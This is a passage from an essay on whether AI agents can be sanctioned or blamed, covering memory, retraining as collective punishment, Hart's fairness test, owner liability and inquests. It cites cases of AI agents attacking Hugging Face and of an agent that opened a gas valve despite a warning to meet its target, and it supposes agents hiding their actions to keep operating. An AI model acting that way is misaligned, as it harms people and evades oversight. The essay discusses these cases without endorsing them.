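Proof that AI agents have intentions would not by itself make sanctions effective. A threat influences someone who learns of it, remembers it and has something to lose. An agent that remembers nothing between sessions can take account of a penalty only if the developer includes it in the agent's training or instructions. An agent with a lasting memory, money of its own and a stable wish to keep operating would be easier to influence directly, but it would also have more reason to hide what it did.

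It is also unclear whom the sanction should reach. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of OpenAI's models. Deleting those copies would not change later ones, while retraining the model would affect every future copy, including copies that had done no wrong. Developers already retrain models without a trial, and few people object when the purpose is repair. Retraining as a punishment, however, would be collective, because it would penalize all future copies for what some earlier copies did.

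Blaming the system fairly would take still more. H. L. A. Hart argued that punishment is fair only for people who had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law, which is why a six-year-old who breaks a window on purpose is not a criminal. An AI agent might understand the law better than most adults and still lack a fair opportunity to obey it, if its training had given it a goal that it could neither examine nor resist. Its developer would have chosen that training, and would have more control over the result than a parent has over a child, because a developer can compare thousands of versions of a system and keep the one that scores best.

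Punishment is also supposed to be unwelcome. If an agent has intentions but no experiences or interests, deleting it may frustrate its plans, but it is hard to see how that would punish it. If the agent does have interests, a court that wanted to punish it would owe it the same protections as any other defendant, including a lawyer, a chance to give its own account and a proportionate penalty, because the court could not consistently treat it as a person only when reaching a verdict.

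Owner liability would still be needed, and it would usually be enough for compensation. The company that ran the chemical plant could owe the families the same amount whether or not its agent deserved blame, just as an employer can be liable when its staff do wrong. But if the agent were a responsible being, making its owner pay would not resolve the complaint that the real wrongdoer had not been condemned.

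Some of what the families want does not depend on punishing anyone. An English inquest establishes how a person died without deciding who is guilty of a crime. A similar public hearing could find that the agent had read the warning about the gas, that it opened the valve anyway to meet its target, and that three managers could have stopped it. Those findings would be worth making even if the agent had no mind. If it had one, any fair judgment of it would have to start from that evidence.
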